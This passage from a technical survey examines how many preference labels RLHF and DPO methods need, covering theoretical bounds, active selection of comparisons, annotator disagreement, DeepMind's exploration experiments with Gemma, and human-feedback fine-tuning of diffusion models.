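Compactness proves that γ is positive but doesn't give its size, and Kang doesn't compute it. Suppose γ = 0.01, roughly the effect of misjudging reward differences by 0.3. With centred rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's formula gives 1/c of about 9 million. If N = 1,000 and Δ_max = 1, the guarantee needs an enormous number of comparisons, about 113 million for ε = 0.01. Tightening the target to ε = 0.001 raises this by only about a fifth, to 135 million.

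The online guarantee is even weaker because its constant c is smaller by a factor of at least exp(8B/β), where B bounds the size of the centred rewards. For B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. An appendix covers a finite list of general preference functions and has a smaller factor of exp(2/β), but its guarantee also depends on a measure of how distinguishable the candidates are, which the paper does not compute.

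Without the margin, the fast rate no longer holds. Comparing two responses with nearly equal rewards n times estimates the difference with a standard error of about 2/√n. If the true gap is about that size, the learner often ranks the wrong response first and loses about that much reward. Reducing the loss to ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, as in an ordinary bandit. Under the KL-regularized objective, such a mistake causes a smaller loss because the model spreads its probability over both responses. Ranking is therefore easier than the KL-regularized objective when the gaps are large, but harder when they can be arbitrarily small.

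Kang defends the margin by noting that people can hardly distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards. But the best answer to a prompt usually has many close paraphrases, so near ties at the top are common. The theorem doesn't cover these ties, even though choosing any of the paraphrases would do no harm.

Because the theorem also requires every candidate to have a margin, it is informative only when the candidates fall into separate groups, as in a finite list. If the candidates form a connected set, such as all linear rewards with weights in a ball, small steps lead from any candidate to any other. By the first step of the proof, none of these steps changes the best response, so all candidates agree on it and there is nothing to learn from labels.

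Kang's simulations use the same kind of problem as those of Wu and colleagues, with five features and six responses. The program generated random problems until it found one in which the best response's reward always exceeded the next best by at least 0.2. The 47th problem met this condition, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average of 1.9. The true reward function therefore had a margin, but the set of candidate reward functions did not, because it included one that assigns zero to every response.

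In 50 online runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, so total regret levelled off. In the offline test, which averaged results over 200 fixed datasets, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). The fitted exponential halves about every 144 comparisons. The experiments used a problem selected for its clear winners, which favours this pattern, and the paper reports no runs with near ties.

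### Data that improve during training

The greedy proofs use the same worst-case ratio in every round. But as the learner's model approaches the optimum, its samples become more like the optimum's, and each new comparison becomes more informative. Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement and prove that it makes ordinary online DPO converge quickly without a bonus if each batch of comparisons is large enough.

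They analyse models of the form p₀(y) · exp(θ · features of y)/Z, where θ is the vector of reward weights divided by β. In each round, the learner samples both responses in every pair from its current model and trains on the new batch alone. Let r be the distance between the learner's θ and the optimal one. The coverage coefficient C(r) compares how much the features vary under the optimal model and under the worst model within distance r. It is at most exp(2r). Leaving out constants and the dimension, a batch of n comparisons gives a new distance of about

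√(C(r)/n).

A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next distance smaller. Suppose the learner starts at r = 5, C(r) equals its upper limit exp(2r), and each batch has 50,000 comparisons. The next table compares sampling each new batch from the current model with sampling the same number of comparisons from the reference model.

| Comparisons so far | Distance, sampling from the current model | Distance, sampling from the reference model |
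|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 0.0087 | 0.47 |
| 150,000 | 0.0045 | 0.38 |

By this formula, reaching 0.0045 with samples from the reference model alone would take about 1.1 billion comparisons. The first batch still has to be large enough for improvement to begin. With 500 comparisons, the formula gives a new distance of 6.6, which is worse than the starting point. Kim and colleagues accept that the required first batch can be exponential in 1/β, and treat this as unavoidable for a learner that starts by sampling from the reference model.

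They prove that, in the worst case, any method that uses only reference samples needs on the order of C/e² comparisons to reach distance e, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. Online DPO needs on the order of R²/e² or C · log(R/e), whichever is larger, where R bounds the length of θ. If rewards are of order 1, R is about 1/β, and the shortfall in regularized value is at most about β · e². Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes about 1/(βε) comparisons plus a multiple of C, up to logarithms and factors of the dimension. As in the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues, coverage adds to the count instead of multiplying it.

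The analysis also suggests making the first batch of labels large, because coverage is poor at the start. The middle batches can shrink quickly if coverage improves fast enough, and a large final batch then provides the precision. Kim and colleagues also give a variant that draws half its samples from a fixed distribution computed in advance. It needs only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on the reference model's coverage.

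In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. Online DPO improved over five rounds. Ordinary DPO, which trained five times on the first round's data, levelled off early and then got worse.

In the second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds of online DPO, compared with 41.3% after three passes of ordinary DPO over fixed data. But online DPO received new labels in every round while ordinary DPO reused its first set, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of better coverage from the benefit of more labels.

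## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

The methods so far request feedback in every round, so the number of rounds T is also the number of queries. But a language model can generate pairs of responses far faster and more cheaply than people can judge them, and a learner can leave some pairs unlabelled. T is then the number of rounds, and L, which is at most T, is the number of labels the learner requests.

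A regret bound over T rounds doesn't limit the number of labels L. If regret is 10 log T, the total after a million rounds is about 138, but the learner may have requested a million labels, most of them long after its choices became nearly perfect. A developer who needs only a final model can stop training then. A service that keeps answering users has to continue, so it needs a rule for when to stop requesting labels.

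Some labels are useless even early on. In the two-response problem of Xie and colleagues, online DPO keeps comparing the plain response with itself. Skipping identical pairs would save all of those labels, but the good response would take just as long to appear.

### Labels on what the learner already knows

Suppose every prompt comes with two responses. For 99% of prompts, the responses differ by one unit of accuracy and have the same tone. For the other 1%, they differ by one unit of tone and are equally accurate. The reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and tone, with both weights equal to 0.5, so the better response wins 62% of the time for either kind of prompt. The learner doesn't know the weights.

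After n labels on one kind of prompt, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 1/√(0.235n), where 0.235 is the variance of a single label. If the learner labels 1,000 random prompts, about 990 labels concern accuracy and 10 concern tone.

| Labels on a feature | Standard error of its weight | Chance of preferring the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.21 | under 1% |
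| 990 | 0.07 | negligible |

The first 100 labels on accuracy are enough to show which response is better, and the other 890 add little. A learner that chose prompts at random would need about 10,000 labels to get 100 on tone. One that stops labelling accuracy prompts after the first 100 and waits for tone prompts needs only 200 labels, though it still takes about 10,000 rounds. If it can pick prompts from a list, it doesn't have to wait.

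### A threshold for buying labels

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards with d features. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, and let Σ be the sum of zzᵀ over all labelled pairs plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The pair's uncertainty is √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), the quantity in SEIKO's bonus applied to a difference. In each round, the learner takes these steps:

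1. Fit the reward weights to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Receive a prompt and draw one response uniformly at random as the opponent.
3. Choose the response with the highest optimistic advantage over the opponent, which is the estimated reward difference plus C times the uncertainty.
4. If the pair's uncertainty is at most a threshold Γ, show the pair to the user without buying a label, and change nothing.
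5. Otherwise, redraw the first response from a separate, slowly changing model, buy a label, and shift that model towards responses with high optimistic advantages.

Let Δ be the smallest non-zero gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it, across all prompts. If Γ is of order Δ/√d, the regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of labels is at most of order d²/Δ², regardless of the number of rounds. Regret here is measured in plain reward and counts only the first response in each pair.

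As with SEIKO's bonus, the uncertainty after n labels in a single direction is about 1/√n, so the learner stops requesting labels in that direction after about 1/Γ². With d directions, the total is about d/Γ² = d²/Δ² labels, up to a logarithmic factor.

Rounds in which the learner skips the label add no regret. When the uncertainty is at most Γ, the optimistic advantage of the chosen response exceeds its true advantage by at most 2CΓ, where C is of order √d and Γ is small enough that 2CΓ is less than Δ. The chosen response had the highest optimistic advantage, so its reward is less than Δ below the best. Every response that isn't the best falls short by at least Δ, so the learner must have picked a best one. The L labelled rounds add regret at the usual rate for linear models, d√L, which comes to d²/Δ.

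With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 labels and a regret of 1,000, even after a million rounds. Setting Γ to zero gives ordinary online learning, with a label in every round and a regret bound of d√T. A million rounds then require a million labels and give a regret bound of 10,000.

The simple formulas don't show the dependence on κ, the smallest slope of the preference curve. Since C grows like 1/κ, the label count is about d²/(κ²Δ²), the same as for the interface of Wang, Liu and Jin with Δ in place of ε. The label limit also assumes that every labelled pair is uncertain. After the test, however, step 5 of the 2024 pseudocode replaces the first response in the pair, and the new pair may have low uncertainty. The simple counting argument therefore strictly covers only a version that labels the pair it tested.

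The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise, the learner may stop requesting labels while its choice is still wrong, and then it loses reward in every later round. Keeping the expected regret low as the number of rounds T grows requires a smaller δ, which brings back a factor of log T.

The learner also has to know Δ to set Γ. Ji, He and Gu suggest trying several values, which would take extra labels. If two good answers to some prompt differ by only 0.001, the formula gives 100 million labels for d = 10. A developer who accepts such a small loss can set the threshold using a tolerance ε instead of Δ. By the same proof, the learner then loses at most ε in each skipped round and requests about d²/ε² labels.

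### Regret against labels

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) proves a similar trade-off for sequences of decisions. In each round, the learner pairs an output of its current model with one from the previous round's model. It then draws random pairs of reward functions from a distribution that is centred on the fitted reward function and is wider where labels are scarce. For each pair, it calculates how much the two functions differ on the reward gap between the outputs, and it requests a label only if the average difference exceeds a threshold.

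If the threshold is T^(−a), with a between 0 and ½, regret grows like T^(1−a) and the number of labels like T^(2a). For a million rounds, with all other factors set to 1:

| Exponent a | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | about 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the average regret per round is 1/√L, so an average shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Adding unlabelled rounds changes neither number. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve this dependence on T for all problems. The constant regret of Ji, He and Gu is consistent with that lower bound because their result assumes a fixed gap, and the worst problem for a given T can have a gap that shrinks as T grows.

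The other factors in Wu and Sun's label bound are large. For a given threshold, the bound grows like d⁴, where d is the number of features, so with ten features this factor is 10,000. Wu and Sun expect that the bound can be improved. Their method's advantage is that it runs faster than earlier methods for this setting. It averages over random reward functions, which is easy, whereas the earlier methods had to search over all reward functions that fit the labels, or over all policies.

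### Choosing prompts from a pool

Developers usually send annotators a random sample of their prompts. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can fail badly. Their example has N prompts with two responses each, and two features. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the better response leads by α/2 in reward on every prompt.

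A learner with far fewer than N labels will probably never draw the exceptional prompt. If it doesn't, and the better response wins every labelled comparison, the most likely weight vector of length at most α is (α, 0). These weights predict a difference of −α/2 on the exceptional prompt, so the learner picks the worse response there and loses α/2.

To make an unbroken run of wins likely, Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1). With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the learner fails with probability at least 98%, and the loss is 9.2. But this loss occurs on one prompt in 10,000, so the average loss over prompts is about 0.0009. Most bounds on regularized value use such an average, and by that measure choosing comparisons at random would do almost no harm here. The theorem concerns the worst prompt, which matters if a rare prompt describes something like a medical emergency.

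Their algorithm, APO, always requests a label for the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty. In the example with accuracy and tone, it would divide its labels about equally between the two features. After L labels, its shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√(κL), leaving out logarithms and a factor for the length of the weight vector. Order d²/(κε²) labels are therefore enough for a shortfall of ε, which is the usual linear-bandit rate multiplied by 1/κ because the labels are comparisons.

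Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone can still waste labels. If the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 1 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another, the better response is clear only in the first pair. APO would label that pair anyway because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead label the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

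They compare the two rules on a problem with d separate features, where all the weights are 1 except one small weight, ε. The uncertainty rule measures every weight to the precision needed for the smallest one, which takes about d/ε² labels. The other rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This saving applies when the goal is to identify the better response in every pair. In training a generative model, picking the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 lowers the reward by only 0.01, so a developer may prefer to leave the closest pairs undecided. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the language model trained on it.

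### Tests on language models

Ji, He and Gu adapted their threshold rule to DPO and called the result ADPO. For each pair of responses, the learner calculates the reward difference that the language model implies. It requests a label if the difference is below 1.5, which means the model gives the response it favours less than an 82% chance of winning. (The paper's formula has this condition reversed, but its explanation and results match the version here.) Otherwise, the learner trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if an annotator had given it.

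ADPO selects comparisons by choice variance, which differs from the uncertainty in the theorem. If the model confidently makes a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar kind of response, the theorem's rule would request a label, but ADPO would train on the wrong prediction.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and about 62,000 already labelled comparisons, and counted how many labels each method used. The average covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

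| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 | 43.20 | 29.26 |
| Threshold 1.2, no pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 28.81 |

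According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version, ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels. The table supports this, but ordinary DPO also scored almost as well when stopped after 35,700 labels as it did with the full set. ADPO's lead over full DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages about 0.3 points lower.

Choosing which pairs to label did not by itself save labels. Without pseudo-labels, models trained with the selection rule scored between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below DPO stopped at 35,700 labels. The pseudo-labels therefore account for the gain, but at the lowest threshold, where the model trained mostly on its own predictions, its GSM8K score fell well below where it started.

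Das and colleagues report larger savings for reward models. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 comparisons that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, on dialogue with a 2-billion-parameter model, the final model from APO's selection beat the one from random selection 60% of the time. For that test, Das and colleagues raised the share of near ties in the training set to 56%, from about 43% in the source data, because they expected this to make random selection less effective.

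*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the uncertainty formula to features from the language model itself. The features for each response are the gradient of its implied reward, which describes how the reward would change if each network weight changed slightly. The method then selects for labelling the pairs whose gradient differences are least like those of earlier pairs. A theorem bounds the reward error in terms of this uncertainty for very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to the transformers used for language models.

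In each iteration, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 pairs and had a reward model label 50 of them. On summarization and question answering, with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than random selection, APO and an earlier heuristic. The comparison with APO was not quite even, because APO kept choosing among responses from the initial model while the other methods received new ones. In one setting, the methods had nearly converged by the last iteration. Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences between methods for larger models and noisier labels.

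*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that earlier heuristic, which favours pairs with the largest implied reward difference. On models of up to 7 billion parameters and with several automatic judges, it did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. In training a 2-billion-parameter model to be harmless, random selection with two of the judges reduced general benchmark scores by about 10 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while the heuristic left them almost unchanged.

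These results don't rule out the other methods, because this heuristic is nearly the opposite of ADPO's rule. Lin and colleagues suggest that the heuristic stops helping as predictions improve. Early in training, a large predicted difference may be wrong, so a label can correct it. Later, such predictions are mostly right, and labels only confirm them.

### When annotators disagree

The uncertainty rules give less weight to a second label on the same pair than to the first. This makes sense if all annotators share one reward function and disagree only by chance, but it can be a mistake if they want different things.

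*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies the second case. The goal is to rank a fixed set of alternatives, such as several language models, by average reward across people and tasks. Each person has their own rewards, between 0 and 1, for each task. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these rewards multiplied by a consistency factor b. The learner samples many person-task pairs and, for each one, asks the person to compare the same two alternatives m times.

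With m = 1, even unlimited data can give the wrong ranking. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 3, in Bradley-Terry units. The average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But A wins 73% of comparisons in the first group and 5% in the second, or 52.6% overall. A would have the same win rate if everyone preferred it by 0.10, so single labels cannot distinguish the two populations.

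Repeated labels can distinguish them because they show how consistent each person is. If p is the probability that a person chooses A, the reward difference for that person is

log(p/(1−p)) = [p − (1−p)] + [p² − (1−p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1−p)³]/3 + …

The probability that A wins the first k comparisons is p^k, so m comparisons give unbiased estimates of the first m terms. In the example, the sum of the first seven terms, averaged over people, favours A, and adding the eighth makes it favour B. This method therefore needs eight labels per person.

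Let Δ now be the smallest difference in average reward between two alternatives. The omitted terms shrink exponentially with m, so the number of repeats only has to grow like log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that every method needs at least this order of repeats. With m comparisons, the probability of any sequence of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. Two populations whose values of p have the same first m moments therefore produce the same distribution of answers, even when their average rewards favour different alternatives.

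A simpler method needs about 1/Δ² repeats. It estimates each person's reward difference by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range, and averages over people. If a person's true difference is at the top of the range, the estimate can be too low but never too high, which creates a bias of order 1/√m that adding more people doesn't remove.

The total number of labels still grows like 1/Δ², as in an ordinary bandit problem. Aiyer and Shao reduce the average number of repeats to a constant by choosing at random how often to ask each person and giving more weight to the rarer long sequences. In simulations, this average stayed between 1 and 2.24 as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002. The maximum number of repeats can be much larger when people are very consistent. For Δ = 0.01, the paper's bias bound requires up to 18 repeats at b = 1 and about 640 at b = 5.

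The repeated labels have to come from the same person. Asking three annotators about each pair and taking a majority vote doesn't reveal how strongly any of them prefers one response. The theory also assumes that a person's answers are independent, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

The bounds for DPO, XPO, APO and the threshold rule assume that everyone shares one reward. In the example, a shared Bradley-Terry reward that is 0.10 higher for A fits the single labels perfectly, so we can't detect from these labels that the assumption is false. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, training on this reward gives a model that produces A 74% of the time. The best model for the average reward would produce A 12% of the time. The shortfall in regularized value is about 0.10, and collecting single labels from more people would not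 reduce it.

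## Label savings measured on language and image models

ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half as many labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later used fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard training on 200,000. They project that their method would need a million labels to match standard training on a billion.

### Four ways to spend the same labels

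The learner was a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The team drew 202,000 different prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, summarization, mathematics and other tasks. It used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt yielded one label, a choice between two responses, and labels arrived in batches of 64.

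A simulator chose the preferred responses instead of people. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability then decided which one won. The same simulator was used to measure performance by comparing the trained model's response to each evaluation prompt with the untrained model's. The win rate is the average probability that the trained model's response wins. Both models always chose the most probable next token in this test, so a model that had learned nothing would score exactly 50%.

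Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Offline** training collects all labels on responses from the initial model, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model on it.
- **Periodic** training does the same in stages. After every 400 batches it retrains both models from scratch on all labels so far, and the new language model writes the next responses.
- **Online** training adjusts both models a little after every batch.
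- **Information-directed exploration** is online training that also chooses which two responses to compare.

All four use a separate reward model. The team also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, as DPO does. The best version of this approach did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model.

### Updating without collapse

The language model learns by a variant of REINFORCE, a rule that raises or lowers the probability of a sampled response in proportion to a signal. The signal is the reward model's predicted chance that the response beats the other response in its pair, minus ½. If the reward model gives response A an 80% chance of beating B, the signal is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B.

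A penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its own recent versions. This resembles SEIKO's step penalty, but SEIKO also has a second penalty that ties the model to its starting point, and this method does not. Since the running average moves too, the language model can eventually drift as far as the reward model pushes it. The training therefore doesn't target the regularized value or its optimum p*.

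Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse, but both gave a worse final model in the team's tests. The team instead adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, the signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25.

One possible reason this helps is that the team samples each token of a response from the five most probable ones at that point. With such samples, a constant positive signal raises, on average, the total probability of those five tokens at the expense of all the others. It could therefore offset a gradual shift of probability towards unlikely tokens, which the balanced signals do not counteract.

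Online training generates 32 responses for every label it uses. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the model writes 16 responses, and the simulator compares two of them. The update uses that pair and the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. The model also writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which provide training pairs that the reward model ranks without a label. The total is 2,048 responses for 64 labels.

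### Choosing the pair with the most disagreement

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Online training picks one at random, while information-directed exploration picks the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagrees most. All the estimates share the large network that processes the prompt and response, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

Each member of the ensemble adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one on responses like those already labelled, so the members come to agree there. They still disagree on unfamiliar responses because their random networks differ. All 100 members learn from the same labels, whereas the bootstrap versions of BRAID and SEIKO create disagreement by training each network on different data.

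For each pair, the learner computes every member's predicted probability p that the first response wins, then takes the variance of p across the members. This separates two reasons why a choice may be hard to predict:

variance of the choice = (average of p(1 − p)) + (variance of p across members).

The first term is the rater's own randomness, which more labels cannot remove. The second is the learner's uncertainty. If every member predicts 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0. The pair is a known tie, so a label on it would teach the learner little. If half of the members predict 10% and the other half 90%, the overall prediction is still 50%, but the terms are 0.09 and 0.16. ADPO's rule would treat these two pairs alike because it depends only on how close the overall prediction is to 50%.

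The ensemble rule also differs from APO's, which compares uncertainties in reward. In the earlier example, one pair had an estimated reward difference of 3 ± 1 and another had 0.1 ± 0.5, and APO would label the first. Converted to winning probabilities, the first range is only 88% to 98% and the second is 40% to 65%, so the ensemble rule would probably label the second.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the task is to classify a remark about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing two of 16 responses at random will often produce a pair like the first, for which a label is nearly useless.

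### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Online training updates more often than offline training and collects labels on the model's own responses as they improve. It also uses the nudge, the extra unlabelled prompts, and the pairs with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, while the offline method trains on random pairs. The win-rate curves show a clear benefit from these changes combined, but they don't isolate the effect of frequent updating.

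The comparison between online training and information-directed exploration is cleaner because the two differ only in how they choose pairs and in the last part of the reward model, which changes from a single linear layer to a small network. The team found that this change did not help the other methods, so the remaining improvement is probably due to exploration. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, periodic and plain online training both help but do not close the gap between offline training and the full method. The paper plots the win rates without tabulating them, so the tenfold saving cannot be divided precisely between updating and exploration.

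Periodic training collects the same data as offline training until its first stage ends, after 400 batches (25,600 labels), so it could not have closed the gap at 20,000 labels. A shorter period would make it more competitive, as the team acknowledges, but would require more retraining from scratch.

The offline baseline benefited from simulator evaluations that its label count excludes. The team saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. For a run of 200,000 labels, that means about 20 checkpoints and 20,000 extra evaluations. Each evaluation returned the exact preference probability, which is more informative than a single choice.

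The best rule for choosing pairs may depend on the rest of the system. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, got their best results with double Thompson sampling. This method picks a reward function at random from those the learner considers plausible, chooses the response with the highest reward under that function, and repeats both steps for the second response. Choosing the most informative pair worked very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it gathered information regardless of whether that helped to find good responses. The language model was fixed in that study but improves continually in the 2026 system, so most of the 16 candidates may already be good enough for any information about them to be useful.

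No theorem covers the 2026 algorithm. SEIKO's proof needs valid uncertainty estimates, and nothing guarantees that 100 small networks on top of a changing language model provide them. The algorithm has no rule for when to stop requesting labels, like Ji, He and Gu's uncertainty threshold, so it uses one label per prompt throughout. The experiment measures only the trained model's win rate, not regret. The pairs with the most disagreement may include poor responses, which would be a drawback if real users had to read them.

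### The projection to a billion labels

To extend the curves, Asghari and colleagues fit the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each method. At n = a the win rate is 50%. Beyond that, the share of comparisons that the trained model loses falls as a power of n, and b determines how fast.

Let a₁ and b₁ belong to information-directed exploration, and a₀ and b₀ to offline training. Offline training with m labels reaches the same win rate as exploration with n labels when

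(m/a₀)^(b₀) = (n/a₁)^(b₁), so m = a₀ · (n/a₁)^k, where k = b₁/b₀.

The gain, m/n, is therefore proportional to n^(k−1). If the two exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10. For it to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the gain must increase 100-fold while the number of labels increases 50-fold. This requires k − 1 = log 100/log 50 ≈ 1.18, so the exponent for exploration must be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training.

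The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. The next table keeps the gain at 20,000 labels fixed at 10 and varies only k.

| Exponent ratio k | Gain at 1 million labels | Offline labels for the same win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.2 | about 1,090 | 1.1 billion |
| 2.4 | about 2,400 | 2.4 billion |

A 10% error in k changes the projected gain by a factor of more than two. The projection also extends far past the data, which had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. A million labels is at least five times the number used for exploration, and a billion is 5,000 times the number used for offline training.

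A flat curve makes matters worse, because a small error in the win rate then means a large error in the number of labels. Suppose, for illustration, that exploration reaches a 70% win rate at 20,000 labels, that the offline method reaches it at 200,000, and that b₀ = 0.1. The formula then gives exploration a win rate of about 87% after a million labels. An error of one percentage point in the offline win rate at 70% would change the matching number of offline labels by about 40%. An average over 1,000 prompts can easily be off by that much, although part of the error cancels because all methods answer the same prompts.

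The assumed shape of the curve adds even more doubt. The formula lets both win rates approach 100%, which assumes that a model of this size could eventually win every comparison. If exploration in the illustration levelled off at 80% instead, offline training would need about 11.5 million labels to match exploration at one million, a gain of about 12. If offline training levelled off below the win rate that exploration reaches, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the gain would be infinite.

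A growing advantage over offline training is plausible in principle, because offline labels all concern responses from the initial model, which contain less information about the best responses as the target gets stricter. The coverage improvement that Kim and colleagues analysed can give online DPO a large advantage of this kind, even without a special choice of pairs. The theory does not predict k, although a ratio of 2 would match the difference between a shortfall that falls like 1/√n and one that falls like 1/n. Those rates describe the distance from the best attainable model, while the fitted curve describes the share of comparisons lost to a fixed opponent. The measured saving of about tenfold has much better support than the projected thousandfold saving.

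### HERO and labels from people

Hiranaka and colleagues tested HERO on a much smaller scale, but with labels from people. The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 for one prompt at a time. In each round, a person marks each image in a batch as good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones.

HERO gets more from these labels in two ways. First, it trains a small network to place good images near the best one and bad images further away. An image's reward is its similarity to the best image, so two images marked "good" can have different rewards. In a test with one prompt, this raised the success rate to 91%, from 78% when good images earned 1 and bad images 0.

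Second, HERO generates the next batch from noise close to the noise that produced good images, with half of the batch starting near the noise that produced the best image. SEIKO's implementation kept the distribution of starting noise fixed. Changing the distribution immediately makes good images more frequent, but starting too often near the noise from a single favourite image can reduce variety. The reported success rates reflect both the retrained model and the stored noise, since the finished system includes both.

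The longest test used the prompt "1 hand", because Stable Diffusion often draws deformed hands. With 1,152 labels, HERO raised the share of normal-looking hands from 11.9% to 34.2%. D3PO, a version of DPO for diffusion models that also learns from people during training, had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels, more than four times as many.

Four other tasks used 512 labels each. The baselines were the original model, the same model with a prompt rewritten by GPT-4, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few example images, here the four best chosen by the evaluators. The table gives success rates averaged over three evaluators.

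| Task | Original model | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 75% |
| Narcissus flowers reflected in a spring | 41% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 99.5% |

HERO was clearly better on the first two tasks. On the mountain task, a rewritten prompt achieved nearly the same result with no labels. On the narcissus task, using four example images came within six percentage points of HERO.

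These tasks did not require much exploration. The original model succeeded on 35% to 42% of images, so a first batch of 64 would contain about 25 good ones. Even for hands, a batch of 128 would contain about 15. If good images appeared only once in a million samples, as in the examples that separate XPO from online DPO, HERO would have none to learn from.

Each of the small label counts also covers only one prompt, while the 20,000 labels in the Gemma experiment covered 20,000 different prompts. Some of the benefit of HERO's training did carry over to other prompts. Training a model to avoid nudity on one prompt raised the share of safe images on 14 others from 57.5% to 87.0%, again with the help of the stored noise.

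### SAIL and a model that labels its own images

In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) cover many prompts by having the diffusion model label its own images. They first train it with a diffusion version of DPO on 50,000 human comparisons, chosen at random from the 851,293 in the public Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset. The model then generates eight images for each new prompt, ranks them, and trains on the best and worst as if a person had compared them.

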